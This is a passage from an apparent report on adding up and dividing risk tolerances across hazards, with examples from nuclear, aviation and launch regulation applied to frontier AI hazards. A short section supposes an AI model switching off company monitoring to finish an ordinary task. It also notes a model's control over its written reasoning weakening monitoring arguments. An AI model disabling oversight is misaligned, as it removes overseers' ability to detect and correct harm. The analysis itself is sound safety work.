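3. The designer compares each family with a frequency-consequence target, which allows a lower frequency for events that would expose the public to more radiation.
4. The designer adds up the risk from all the families and compares the total with cumulative limits, which include the two US health objectives.
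5. For the less frequent events that the plant's design must handle, the designer runs a deterministic analysis in which only safety-grade equipment works. The radiation dose must stay within regulatory limits.

Suppose a design has ten event families, each of which meets its own target and exposes a nearby resident to a yearly risk of prompt death of one in ten million. These risks add up to one in a million, twice the health objective, so the design would pass step 3 but fail step 4.

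The check on individual families is still useful because it shows the designer which events to work on. Step 4 then uses a calculation to check what is only an assumption in the AI cyber template by Goemans and colleagues.

*INSAG-25*, a 2011 report by an expert group that advises the IAEA, describes a broader approach called integrated risk-informed decision-making. The decision-maker considers deterministic and probabilistic results together with other factors such as operating experience, and neither analysis automatically overrides the other. A plant with a low CDF must still meet the limit on cladding temperature, and a plant that passes every deterministic test may still need improvement if its CDF is too high.

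The reactor in the NRC's study is a case of this second kind. The plant was licensed and operating, yet the reactor's estimated CDF in 2012 was above the guideline. Integrated decision-making has no formula for settling such a conflict. The decision-maker must consider both results and explain the choice, which leaves a lot to judgement.

US rules for new reactors are moving towards measures of total risk. Gordon and colleagues report that the NRC has adopted a licensing approach that suits any reactor technology and uses Level 3 measures. This seems to refer to Part 53, the optional rules that depart from the single-failure rule. However, Part 53 does not require a Level 3 PRA for a licence, and Anderson describes it as one of several acceptable approaches.

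### Leaving out very small hazards

No analyst can model everything that might damage a reactor, so PRAs leave out hazards that seem too small to matter, a practice called screening. *Screening of Other External Hazards in Generation III+ and Generation IV Nuclear* (Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues, 2026) explains that for older US plants, analysts may leave out an external hazard if it contributes less than 1 per million reactor-years (10⁻⁶ per year) to the CDF, which is 1% of the CDF guideline of 100 per million.

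The rule works well for the reactor in the NRC's study, where a hazard of that size would change a total of 151 by less than 1%. It would be misleading for the AP1000, a newer design by Westinghouse with a total CDF of only 2.2 per million:

| Hazard | AP1000 CDF per million reactor-years |
|---|---|
| Internal events | 0.4 |
| Flood | 0.2 |
| Fire | 0.7 |
| Earthquake | 0.9 |
| **Total** | **2.2** |

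Including a single omitted hazard of just under 1 per million could raise this total by 45%. Every hazard in the table is below 1 per million, so an analyst who applied the old rule to all of them would arrive at a total of zero.

The NRC therefore advises analysts to adjust the screening level to the plant's own risk. For a reactor with a CDF from internal events of about one in a million years, the level falls to one accident in 100 million years.

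Fiely and colleagues, who work for Westinghouse, object that this creates a lot of work for very little safety. A solar flare can cut off a plant's outside power by disturbing the electricity grid. Flares stronger than one in March 1989 happen about once every 50 years. If a modern plant has a one-in-a-million chance of core damage after losing outside power, such flares add about 0.02 in a million per year to the chance of core damage, which is too much to screen out. Still stronger flares might damage the plant's control systems. Nobody has observed one in 400 years of records, so Fiely and colleagues can only make a rough statistical estimate of how often such flares happen.

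Meteorites raise a similar problem. A cautious estimate is that one would strike close enough to devastate the plant 0.06 times per million years, six times the adjusted limit. Part of this frequency comes from objects more than 1.5 kilometres across, which would cause a global disaster whether or not the reactor survived. A super-eruption at Yellowstone, estimated to happen 1.4 times per million years, would also destroy the whole area around a nearby plant.

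The paper suggests several changes. One is to set the screening level at 1% of the total from all hazards, which would be about 0.02 per million for the AP1000. Another is to leave out events whose direct effects would be much worse than the nuclear accident they cause.

Setting the screening level as a percentage of the total keeps it in proportion as plants become safer. Excluding events like giant meteorites also makes sense when deciding whether to build the reactor, since the reactor would add little to the harm the event itself causes. But the exclusion should depend on that comparison of harms, because difficulty in estimating a hazard is no evidence that it is small.

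A limit on the size of each omitted hazard also doesn't limit their sum. If an analyst leaves out 20 hazards that could each contribute up to 1% of the total, the omissions could amount to 20%. In the four-hazard example, an AI developer that ignored every hazard with a yearly risk below 0.01% could leave out ten and miss a combined yearly risk of almost 0.1%, nearly half of the overall tolerance.

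## Dividing an overall tolerance among hazards and successive models

A developer can also start from the overall tolerance and give each hazard a share of it as a threshold. If the shares add up to no more than the tolerance, a model that stays within every threshold has an acceptable total risk. It is hard to decide how large each share should be and what to do when the next model arrives.

### Choosing the shares

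In the four-hazard example, dividing the 0.2% tolerance equally gives each hazard a share of 0.05%, and only manipulation is within its share. Unequal shares can change which hazards fail, but the model fails under any valid division because its risks add up to 0.28%. The developer has to remove 0.08 percentage points of risk, and the shares determine which hazards that reduction must come from.

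Suppose that removing 0.01 percentage points costs $4 million for biological weapons, $1 million for cyberattack, $10 million for loss of control and $2 million for manipulation. Suppose also that the developer can't cut any risk by more than half. Three possible divisions are:

| Hazard | Present risk | Equal shares | Same percentage cut for all | Cheapest cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.057% | 0.055% |
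| Cyberattack | 0.06% | 0.05% | 0.043% | 0.03% |
| Loss of control | 0.09% | 0.05% | 0.064% | 0.09% |
| Manipulation | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.036% | 0.025% |
| **Total** | **0.28%** | **0.20%** | **0.20%** | **0.20%** |
| **Cost** | | **$53 million** | **$39 million** | **$18 million** |

Giving each hazard an equal share of the tolerance costs almost three times as much as the cheapest division, mainly because reducing the risk of loss of control is so expensive. Cutting every risk by the same percentage gives the largest allowance to whichever hazard had the highest risk to begin with. The cheapest division leaves the risk of loss of control unchanged at 0.09%, which would be a poor choice if that catastrophe could kill far more people than the others.

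Calculation can't determine which division is best, because each leaves a different mix of dangers and distributes the burden differently. Within a company, every team has a reason to ask for a larger share of the tolerance, so someone who can weigh one hazard against another would have to decide. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set risk limits, since the public bears the risk.

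Fixed shares can also lead a developer to reject an acceptable model. Risks of 0.07%, 0.04%, 0.04% and 0.03% add up to 0.18%, which is within the 0.2% tolerance, but the first exceeds an equal share of 0.05%. The developer could give that hazard some of the allowance that the others don't use. This is sound as long as the shares still add up to 0.2%. The developer is then in effect checking the total, though, and the shares serve mainly as targets for the separate teams.

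A careful developer would also reserve part of the tolerance for hazards missing from its list. If it reserves 0.02%, each hazard's equal share falls to 0.045%, and the risk from manipulation also exceeds its share.

### One in a billion per flight hour

Aircraft designers work to a limit that came from this kind of division. A catastrophic failure condition is a failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Its average probability should be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the figure to British regulators' work on the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s. They reasoned as follows:

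1. The probability of a severe accident was about one in a million per flight hour.
2. Roughly 10% of such accidents came from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems. The limit for all of these together should therefore be one in ten million.
3. An aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions in its systems. An equal share for each is one in a billion.

The regulators took the third step, giving each failure condition a fixed share of the tolerance, because adding up the risk from every hazard on Concorde had proved onerous and somewhat impractical. An engineer could then assess one failure condition without knowing the results for the other 99.

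The guarantee depends on the assumed number of conditions. If an aircraft had 300 conditions, each at the limit, the total would be three in ten million. The FAA accepts a calculated probability up to three times the limit as "on the order of" one in a billion. If all 300 conditions were at that higher level, the total would be nine in ten million, almost as high as the rate of severe accidents from all causes that the British regulators started from.

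That is an extreme case, since many conditions may be far below the limit. The FAA also doesn't rely on the number alone. Engineers must normally show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. Even a calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur. The FAA says the figures are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them because aircraft designed with these methods have proved acceptably safe in service.

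AI developers have no comparable accident rate to start from and no long service record to check the result against. They also have less need to divide the tolerance. Doing so spared aircraft engineers from adding up about 100 probabilities, but an AI developer with four estimates can simply add them.

### One limit for three launch hazards

US regulators of commercial rocket launches replaced separate risk limits for each hazard with one limit on their total. A launch can harm the public through falling debris, a release of toxic chemicals, or a blast wave that causes injuries far from the explosion. Until 2016, the expected number of casualties from each of these could not exceed 30 in a million per launch. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) set one limit of 100 in a million, or 1 in 10,000, for the three combined.

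The separate limits had already capped the total at 90 in a million, so the new rule was looser. No launch that met the old limits would fail the new one, but some that had failed would now pass:

| Launch (invented figures) | Debris | Toxic release | Blast | Total per million | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 29 | 29 | 29 | 87 | Pass | Pass |
| Second | 50 | 5 | 5 | 60 | Fail | Pass |

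The old rule rejected the second launch although its total risk was lower. Judging launches by their total risk corrects this and lets an operator spend money on whichever hazard is cheapest to reduce.

The FAA followed the US Air Force, which had conducted more than 5,000 launches under the limit of 30 in a million before switching to a combined limit of 100 in 2010. NASA adopted the same figure that year. The companies that commented on aggregating the three hazards supported it, but the FAA's decision to express the limit to one significant figure was more controversial. Any estimate between 100 and 150 in a million rounds down to 1 in 10,000, so the launch would pass.

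ACTA, a company that had built software for estimating the uncertainty in these calculations, objected that this raised the effective limit to 50% above Air Force and NASA practice. It suggested setting the limit at 9 in 100,000, so that rounding would allow no more than 95 in a million. The FAA replied that estimates were too uncertain to distinguish 100 in a million from 149 in a million. For one launch of the Delta II rocket, which had failed 9 times in 227 flights, valid methods gave average failure probabilities from below 2% to above 4%.

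The FAA was right about the precision of the estimates, but the true risk could be higher or lower than estimated, and a launch estimated at 149 might really be at 250. Rounding resolves that uncertainty in the operator's favor. If an AI developer treated its 0.2% tolerance the same way, a total of 0.249% would pass, but the 0.28% in the four-hazard example would still fail.

The combined limit also has gaps. The FAA set separate limits of 1 in 10,000 for launch and reentry on missions that reach orbit, so a mission with both could carry twice that risk. ACTA noted that neither limit covered a spacecraft that fails its health check in orbit and eventually falls back uncontrolled. The FAA agreed, explaining that the law lets it license only deliberate reentries. It kept a single limit for suborbital flights because nothing separates the launch from the inevitable descent a few minutes later.

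The FAA left in place an older inconsistency in its limits on the risk to any one person. Expendable rockets had a limit of one in a million for each hazard, while reusable vehicles had the same limit for the whole mission. The rules therefore allowed up to three times as much risk to someone near an expendable rocket.

The present rule on collective risk, in the eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, still adds up the risks from the same three hazards. The FAA's administrator decides how to treat risk from any other hazard. An AI regulator could use a similar arrangement for a hazard that nobody had allowed for when dividing the tolerance, but it would have to decide whether that hazard counts toward the existing limit or gets its own.

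### British limits for single accidents and for the total

British nuclear regulators use limits at several levels. The ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), which the Office for Nuclear Regulation revised in 2020, include these yearly figures for accidents. Doses are in millisieverts (mSv), a unit of radiation dose:

| What the figure covers | Basic safety level | Basic safety objective |
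|---|---|---|
| Any single accident at a facility that could give a person on the site more than 2,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| All accidents at a facility that could give a person off the site more than 1,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Death of a particular person, from all accidents at the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 100 or more deaths, from all accidents at the site | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

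A facility should meet the basic safety level, and the objective marks a risk that ONR considers broadly acceptable. Neither is a legal limit here. Operators must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, even when they already meet the level or the objective.

If ten different accidents could each give a worker more than 2,000 mSv, and each had a frequency of 1 in 10,000 years, each would just meet its limit. But one of the ten would happen every 1,000 years on average. The expected number of deaths would depend on whether a worker was present and how likely the dose was to kill. Because such risks add up, the ONR tells its inspectors to check the site's total risk, especially when single accidents come close to their limits.

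For the public, ONR sets stricter limits for a single facility than for the whole site. A facility that just met all the dose limits for people off the site would expose a person there to a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the site's limit. Operators often give each facility a quota, and ONR expects them to add up the quotas and compare the total with the site's limit.

ONR also wants balanced risks, with no class of accident contributing much more than about a tenth of a facility's frequency target. This discourages a designer from letting one bad accident use nearly the whole allowance. A tenth suits a facility with many kinds of accident, but four AI hazards that together use the whole tolerance average a quarter each.

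In July 2026 ONR began consulting on a simpler version, which it plans to publish by the end of the year. It proposes to call the numerical targets "risk indicators" and to merge the separate figures for deaths on and off the site (ONR, 2026). The draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (ONR, 2026) keeps limits for both single accidents and totals, but its chapter on the risk framework omits the advice on quotas and the one-tenth share.

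### Splitting a hazard to pass

When each hazard has its own limit, a developer can pass without making anything safer. A hazard with a yearly risk of 0.12% exceeds a limit of 0.1%. If the developer divides it into two hazards of 0.06% each, both pass, although the total risk is still 0.12%.

For example, a developer might present attacks on power grids and attacks on hospitals as separate hazards, each with its own safety case. Splitting the targets into four groups at 0.03% each would make the result look even better. Merging hazards has the opposite effect. Two hazards of 0.06% and 0.05% would fail if the developer argued them as one.

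A developer can raise its total allowance unintentionally by dividing hazards into more categories. Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons, while OpenAI treats these weapons as one category. Anthropic's division is practical because the two kinds of weapon require different skills and tests. But if both companies allowed a risk of 0.1% for each category, Anthropic would allow 0.2% in total for these weapons and OpenAI would allow 0.1%.

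Splitting a hazard helps a developer meet the thresholds only if each new hazard brings a new allowance. When thresholds are shares of a fixed total, the developer has to divide the hazard's share too. If the developer splits a hazard with a 0.1% share in half, each half gets 0.05%, and a risk of 0.06% from each half would fail.

Aviation guidance keeps designers from gaining anything by presenting each cause of a failure separately. In a worked example, the FAA adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of faults that lead to the same failure condition and compares the sum with one in a billion. The equivalent for AI would be to define each hazard by its outcome, such as mass death from a pathogen, and add up the probabilities of every route to that outcome.

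Even then, someone has to decide which outcomes count as different. A list that outsiders set in advance, like the four risks that all signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must consider, makes it harder for a company to choose convenient boundaries. Checking the total risk makes the boundaries matter much less, as long as the categories cover every outcome exactly once.

### Limit lines for large accidents

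Some regulators divide their tolerance by the size of the accident. They draw a line on a graph that shows, for each number of deaths *N*, the highest frequency they tolerate for accidents that kill at least *N* people. Engineers plot the curve for a plant or railway on the same graph, and the plant or railway passes if its curve stays below the line everywhere.

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that such lines give inconsistent judgements and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. They prefer to minimise expected disutility, or the average harm from accidents.

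An invented example shows how an inconsistency can arise. Suppose a safety limit allows up to 1,000 accidents per million years that kill at least 10 people, and up to 10 per million years that kill at least 1,000. Plant A has only accidents that kill 10 people, and Plant B has only accidents that kill 1,000. Each plant then adds an identical warehouse, where accidents that kill 10 people happen 500 times per million years.

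| System | Accidents killing 10, per million years | Accidents killing 1,000, per million years | Highest use of the limit | Expected deaths per million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 500 | 0 | 50% | 5,000 |
| Plant B | 0 | 6 | 60% | 6,000 |
| Plant A and warehouse | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 10,000 |
| Plant B and warehouse | 500 | 6 | 60% | 11,000 |

If analysts rank the systems by how close they come to the limit, Plant A is better on its own but worse once both companies add the same warehouse. Ranking by expected deaths doesn't reverse the order, because the warehouse adds 5,000 expected deaths to each system.

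The same thing could happen with AI hazards. A developer might rank two models by how much of each separate limit they use, then find that adding the same new feature to both reverses the ranking. Comparing average harm avoids this, but it treats one accident with 1,000 deaths like 100 accidents with 10 deaths each unless the analyst gives large accidents more weight. Minimising average harm also only ranks the available options, so a regulator still needs a separate rule for refusing all of them.

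### Changes to a plant that already carries risk

A tolerance also has to cover changes made after the first approval. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 explains how the agency uses risk estimates when the owner of a US nuclear plant asks to change its licence, for instance to test some equipment less often. The permitted increase in core damage frequency (CDF) depends on the plant's existing total:

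| Increase in CDF per million reactor-years | When the NRC will normally consider it |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | In most cases, unless the plant's total may be well above 100 |
| 1 to 10 | Only if the owner can reasonably show that the total is below 100 |
| More than 10 | Normally not at all |

The limits for large early releases are ten times lower. The numbers are guidelines, and the NRC also considers whether the plant would keep enough safety margin and independent layers of protection.

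For example, the NRC's Level 3 study estimated one reactor's total at 151 per million as of 2012, so a change adding 5 would not have qualified. With newer equipment the estimate fell to 93.4, so the same change would qualify. After two such changes the total would be 103.4, and a third would not qualify.

Twenty changes that each raise the CDF by 0.9 per million would all fall in the lowest band, but together they would raise it by 18 per million. The NRC therefore expects owners to track the cumulative effect of their changes, and its reviewers take that history into account. An owner can also combine several changes in one request, so that a reduction in risk from one offsets an increase from another.

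Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has a comparable rule for sites with several facilities. Most new safety cases hardly affect a site's total risk, so ONR normally looks only at the facility concerned. If an operator adds a major new risk, or the risk from one facility rises significantly, ONR expects a new calculation for the whole site.

### Added risk when several AI models are available

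AI developers also use rules about added risk, but they don't state a total risk to which those rules relate. Meta tests whether a model would uniquely enable an attack, and Anthropic allows arguments from marginal risk. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

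A good reason to consider added risk is that withholding a model deprives its users of benefits and protects nobody if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. Similarly, the ONR's guidance on decision-making at nuclear sites includes the balance of risk between sites with different operators, because stopping work at one can increase the risk at another.

The first difficulty is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the models now available carry a combined yearly risk of 0.1%, and a rule permits any release that adds no more than 0.02 percentage points. After five releases that each add the full amount, the total is 0.2%, and after ten it is 0.3%, even though every release obeyed the rule. Under a rule like the NRC's, the fifth release would use up a 0.2% tolerance, and later models could add almost nothing unless somebody reduced the existing risk.

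Another problem arises when models are substitutes. Suppose two companies offer models that are equally useful to a bioweapons attacker, and the yearly risk is 0.08% if either is available. Each company can correctly say that its own model adds no risk, since attackers could use the other. The two added risks sum to zero, but withdrawing both models would remove the whole 0.08%. Neither company could do this alone, but an agreement between them, or a rule that binds both, could.

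Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. An attacker might use one for planning and another, with weaker filters, for a step that the first refuses. If each company compares its model's abilities only with those of one other model, both companies could miss this risk.

When a company releases a new version of a model, the total risk depends partly on whether it withdraws the old one. If the old model has a risk of 0.10% and the new one has a risk of 0.12%, withdrawing the old model means that the total rises by only 0.02 percentage points. If both remain in use and attract different attackers, the total could be as high as 0.22%. A company that has published a model's files can't withdraw them, so that model's risk still counts against any shared tolerance.

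It isn't clear who should keep track of the total risk across companies. Under the EU's Code, each signatory considers the overall systemic risk of its own model. If ten models each had a risk of 0.2%, the total could be 2%, or much less if they were close substitutes. A company can't calculate this total because it doesn't have its competitors' test results or know how well their safeguards work. A regulator with access to this information from every company could try to estimate it.

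British radiation rules offer a small precedent for dividing a limit among organisations. In normal operation, a member of the public may receive no more than 1 mSv a year. Where several sites are close together, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wants a lower constraint on each, and official guidance recommends less than 0.3 mSv per source. Three neighbouring operators could each use their full allowance and the public would still receive less than 1 mSv.

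Radiation doses are easier to divide than catastrophe risks because inspectors can measure them and equal doses from different sites have the same effect. Dividing an AI tolerance would also raise a question of fairness. If the first few companies used all of it, a newcomer could release a model only if those companies gave up some of their share, even if the newcomer's model were safer.

### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

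Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies use a limit on risk to set their capability thresholds. The company first defines the risk it will accept. It then builds a risk model, which maps the steps from an AI model's abilities to harm. It uses this to work out how capable the AI model can become before the risk exceeds the limit, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. Day-to-day decisions can then depend mainly on capability tests, which are more reliable than risk estimates.

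The biological risk in the four-hazard example shows how a share of the tolerance could become a practical requirement. That risk was 0.08%, with 0.03% from stolen files and 0.05% from the public model, where 5% of attempts got past the safeguards. To meet an equal share of the tolerance, 0.05%, the developer could improve the safeguards until only 2% of attempts get through. This would reduce the public model's contribution to 0.02% and the total biological risk to 0.05%.

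Suppose that a more capable successor doubles the chance of catastrophe, from 1% to 2% for attempts that get past the public model's safeguards and from 0.03% to 0.06% for stolen files. Theft alone would exceed the 0.05% share, so even a perfect filter on the public model would not be enough. The developer would need better protection for its files before the new model became that capable. Theft would use the whole share once the model was about 1.7 times as helpful to an attacker as the current one, so the developer could use that level as a capability threshold.

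Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in setting the risk limit first. It lets a company direct safety spending consistently across hazards, and makes it harder to wait for the risk estimate before deciding what is acceptable. It also avoids committing the company to particular safeguards too early, because the company can switch to better ones that meet the same limit.

They object to relying on the limit mainly because AI risks are extremely hard to estimate. A strict limit could also encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. They therefore recommend that risk limits inform decisions without determining them, and that the limits play a larger role as estimates improve. In the example, small changes to the assumed number of attackers or their chance of success would move the capability threshold, so a developer should not treat 1.7 as a precise boundary.

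To set the limit, the company or regulator also has to make value judgements about how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how cautious to be when these are uncertain. It has to make the same judgements about each share when it divides the tolerance. For example, a hazard that is expensive to reduce might deserve a larger share, but only if the people exposed to it would accept that reasoning.

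At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define these thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or other factors. Companies have since relied mostly on capabilities, and their low scores for risk tolerance in the study by Stelling and colleagues reflect this. The EU's Code also leaves risk estimates optional. Companies have therefore adopted the proposal's capability thresholds largely without the risk limits that were meant to justify where those thresholds are set.

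## What dependence between hazards does to the total

Dependence between hazards can raise or lower the total risk. If one event causes several catastrophes at once, the catastrophes cluster in fewer years, so the probability of at least one in a given year falls. If several safety arguments rest on the same mistaken assumption, each of those hazards is more dangerous than the developer estimated, and the total rises. One hazard can also make another worse, which adds scenarios that neither hazard's safety argument covers. Knowing only that hazards are correlated is therefore not enough to tell whether the sum of their separate risks is too high or too low.

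### One cause behind several catastrophes

In the four-hazard example, suppose that one event, such as a hostile group stealing the model's files, has a 0.03% chance each year of leading to all four catastrophes. That event then accounts for 0.03 percentage points of each hazard's risk. Among 10,000 imagined years, 3 contain all four catastrophes. The remaining catastrophes are 5 biological, 3 from cyberattack, 6 from loss of control and 2 from manipulation, and these almost never fall in the same year. The number of years with at least one catastrophe is therefore 3 + 5 + 3 + 6 + 2 = 19, or 0.19%.

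| Yearly figure | Independent hazards | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least one catastrophe | 0.28% | 0.19% |
| Probability of all four | About 2 in 10 trillion | 3 in 10,000 |
| Expected number of catastrophes | 0.0028 | 0.0028 |
| Expected deaths, at 10,000 per catastrophe | 28 | 28 |

The total is now just inside the 0.2% tolerance, although no hazard has become less likely. A year with all four catastrophes is now more than a billion times as likely. Expected deaths stay the same if the harms are additive, but 120,000 of the 280,000 deaths now fall in just three years.

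The overlap has to be large to change the verdict. Each 0.01 percentage points of risk shared by all four hazards counts once instead of four times, which lowers the total by 0.03 points. To bring 0.28% down to 0.20%, the common cause must contribute almost 0.027 points to each hazard, more than half of the manipulation risk. A cause that links only two hazards lowers the total much less. Even if every biological catastrophe happened in the same year as a loss-of-control catastrophe, the total would fall only to 0.20%.

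The choice of measure also affects how much a developer gains by removing the common cause. Removing it would cut the probability of at least one catastrophe by about a sixth, from 0.19% to 0.16%. It would cut the expected number of catastrophes by more than 40%, from 28 to 16 per 10,000 years. A developer that looked only at the probability might spend its money elsewhere.

### An assumption that several safety cases share

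Suppose all four teams assume the capability tests reveal everything the model can do. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance this assumption is wrong, in which case every risk is five times the team's figure. The total is 0.28% if the assumption holds and about 1.4% if it fails, so the average is (0.9 × 0.28%) + (0.1 × 1.4%), or 0.392%.

The separate verdicts also change, because the average biological risk rises from 0.08% to 0.112% and the average loss-of-control risk rises from 0.09% to 0.126%, so both exceed the per-hazard threshold of 0.1%.

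This error arose before the figures were added, when each team reported a risk that applies only if the assumption is true. Average risks add up correctly even when the errors behind them are linked, as the IAEA's rules for adding risks imply.

Sharing the assumption changes the spread of possible totals. If each team relied on a different assumption, with an independent 10% chance of failing, the average total would still be 0.392%. But all four figures would be wrong together in only one case in 10,000, compared with one in ten when the teams share an assumption.

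Two recent cases suggest what such assumptions look like. The setting that turned off Anthropic's biological weapons filters also turned off logging, so any other safety argument that relied on those logs would have been weaker than it looked. GPT-6 Astra's greater control over its written reasoning weakens every argument that depends on reading that reasoning, including arguments about sabotage, cyberattack and hidden abilities.

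A failed assumption can raise the probability of every hazard and still leave the hazards independent, so the catastrophes need not happen in the same year. A developer therefore can't cite a shared weakness as a reason to reduce the sum unless it has also checked whether that weakness makes the separate figures too low.

### Combinations that no single argument covers

A model might switch off part of a company's monitoring to finish an ordinary task. The team responsible for loss-of-control risk treats this as a minor incident because the model does nothing else. The team responsible for biological weapons risk relies on the same monitoring to spot dangerous users and assumes it is always on. Neither team counts the risk that an attacker gets help while the monitoring is off.

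If the monitoring is off 2% of the time, and the biological risk is then 0.8% a year instead of 0.08%, the combination adds 0.02 × 0.72, or about 0.014 percentage points. This is small next to the total of 0.28%, but the sum would omit it even if each team had done its own work carefully.

Nuclear analysts face the same problem when they model each hazard separately. An earthquake can start a fire, but adding the results of an earthquake model and an ordinary fire model leaves such fires out. The IAEA expects analysts to estimate an extra term for the interaction or justify omitting it, and it prefers a single integrated model where possible. An integrated model also lets analysts see directly which piece of equipment matters most across all hazards, which may take further work with separate models.

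In *Integrated Site Risk for Two-Unit Site*, Cooper, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe a combined accident at the two-reactor site in the NRC's Level 3 study. A very strong earthquake cuts off power, damages the lining of the used-fuel pools and splashes water out. Operators have about 10 hours to start refilling the pools and about 22 hours to start spraying water inside the reactors' containment buildings. Both jobs need the same portable equipment, water supplies and people. Analysts who studied the pools and the reactors separately could assume in each analysis that all of these were available.

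The competition for equipment arises only within a narrow range of earthquake strengths. After weaker earthquakes, the pools don't need refilling for days. After the strongest, nobody could refill them because the area would be too radioactive or too badly damaged. An analyst who checked only a typical case and the worst case would miss the competition.

The selected combinations of releases from both reactors and the pools have a total frequency of only about 0.03 per million years. The analysts estimated their consequences by adding the radiation doses from the reactors to those from the pools, assuming that the harms add up.

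### The search for dependencies between two reactors

The NRC also estimated how often a single accident would damage both reactors at this site. Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues published the full analysis in 2025, and Cooper and Kuritzky summarised it in July 2026. The two reactors are nearly identical, and the analysis covers accidents that start while both are running. The team searched for dependencies in three phases:

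1. **Events that reach both reactors.** The team kept an initiating event if it would shut down both reactors, either at once or after conditions at one or both got worse. The list included earthquakes, high winds, some fires, losses of outside power and losses of service water.
2. **Shared resources and systems.** The reactors share electrical switchyards, an alternative power source and some emergency water. They also share portable pumps, and several of their buildings are connected.
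3. **Less visible links.** The team looked for identical components, equipment close enough to suffer the same damage, shared staff or procedures, accidents that spread from one reactor to the other, and structures that an earthquake would affect in the same way.

The order saved work because the team had to examine the later kinds of dependency only for events that can affect both reactors. The team judged the reactors mostly independent, except in earthquakes and certain fires.

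Some links could help as well as harm. Both crews have the same training and procedures, so they might make the same mistake, but their shared training can also help them respond well. Whoever searches for links must therefore record how each one works, since counting them would not show whether they raise the risk.

### From one damaged reactor to two

The analysts already had a list of minimal cut sets for core damage at one reactor. For each of these combinations of failures, they estimated how often the same accident would also damage the other reactor:

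*F*(both) = *F*(one) × *s* × (*c* + *p* − *cp*)

*F*(one) is how often this combination damages the first reactor, and *s* is the share of its initiating events that affect both reactors. The coupling factor, *c*, is the probability that the same failure happens at the second reactor, given that it happened at the first, and *p* is the average probability that the initiating event damages a reactor's core by any route. The last bracket is the probability that the second reactor is damaged through the shared failure, independently of it, or both.

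One example begins with bad weather that cuts off outside power. Two circuit breakers must then open so that the emergency generators can supply the plant, but a common fault stops both from opening. This combination damages the first reactor 1.368 times per million years. In 62.5% of such power losses, the second reactor loses outside power too. The coupling factor is 0.2, and *p* is 0.00231:

1.368 × 0.625 × (0.2 + 0.00231 − 0.00046) = 0.173 per million years

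If the coupling factor were zero, the result would be 0.002 per million. Nearly all the estimated risk to both reactors from this combination therefore comes from the assumption that the breakers at the second reactor may share the fault.

The analysts repeated the calculation for the most important cut sets and added the results. For weather-related power losses, 315 of the 14,554 cut sets accounted for about 95% of the core damage, so they did the calculation for those 315 and scaled up the total.

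### What the calculation found

Damage to both reactors came to 13 per million years (1.3 × 10⁻⁵), compared with 125 per million (1.25 × 10⁻⁴) for one reactor. The table groups the detailed results by hazard:

| Initiating events | Damage to a given reactor, per million years | Damage to both, per million years | Both as a share of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | 52.4 | 0.3 | 0.6% |
| Loss of outside power | 39.6 | 1.8 | 5% |
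| High winds | 13.8 | 0.8 | 6% |
| Earthquakes | 10.8 | 6.9 | 63% |
| Loss of service water | 8.8 | 3.2 | 37% |
| **Total** | **125** | **13.0** | **10%** |

The share for wind follows from the study's own frequencies, although Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues give it in their text as less than 1%.

In this table, earthquakes cause 9% of the damage to a single reactor but 53% of the damage to both. Fires are the largest source of damage to a single reactor but cause almost none of the damage to both. A hazard's rank when considered separately is therefore a poor guide to its importance in a joint accident. An AI developer that concentrated on its largest separate risk could overlook a smaller one that is much more likely to lead to others.

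The strength of the earthquake matters too. In the weakest band of earthquakes, about 6% of accidents that damage one reactor damage both, while in the two strongest bands all of them do. Weak shaking leaves most equipment working, so an accident usually needs further failures that may not happen at both reactors, whereas very strong shaking breaks the same structures at both.

The frequency of damage to at least one reactor is the sum for the two reactors minus the overlap:

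125 + 125 − 13 = 237 per million years (2.37 × 10⁻⁴)

Dependence therefore reduces the simple sum of 250 by only about 5%, so treating the reactors as independent would hardly change the total. But it would make the estimate of how often both reactors are damaged in the same year far too low. That estimate would be about 0.016 times per million years, and the study's is more than 800 times higher.

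The figure of 237 is probably too low. The 125 for one reactor equals the sum of the events in the table, all of which can reach both reactors. It seems to leave out events that threaten only one, which would explain why it is lower than the study's earlier total of 151. The two totals include the same figures for earthquakes and wind, and differ only in those for fires and internal events. With 151 for each reactor and the same overlap, the frequency of damage to at least one would be 289 per million.

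### Why the coupling factors are cautious

The analysts had little evidence for the coupling factors. Plants rarely record a fault that disables many identical components at once, and the NRC's data do not show how often such faults cross from one reactor to another. The team also had limited time, and its software could not easily handle a full model of both reactors. It therefore chose a few general values that it expected to be too high:

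| Failure | Coupling factor |
|---|---|
| Most faults common to several components | 0.2 |
| Faults common to large groups, such as all the service water pumps | 1.0 |
| Some operator actions | 0.1 |
| Failure to restore outside power | 1.0 |
| Many failures caused by an earthquake | 1.0 |

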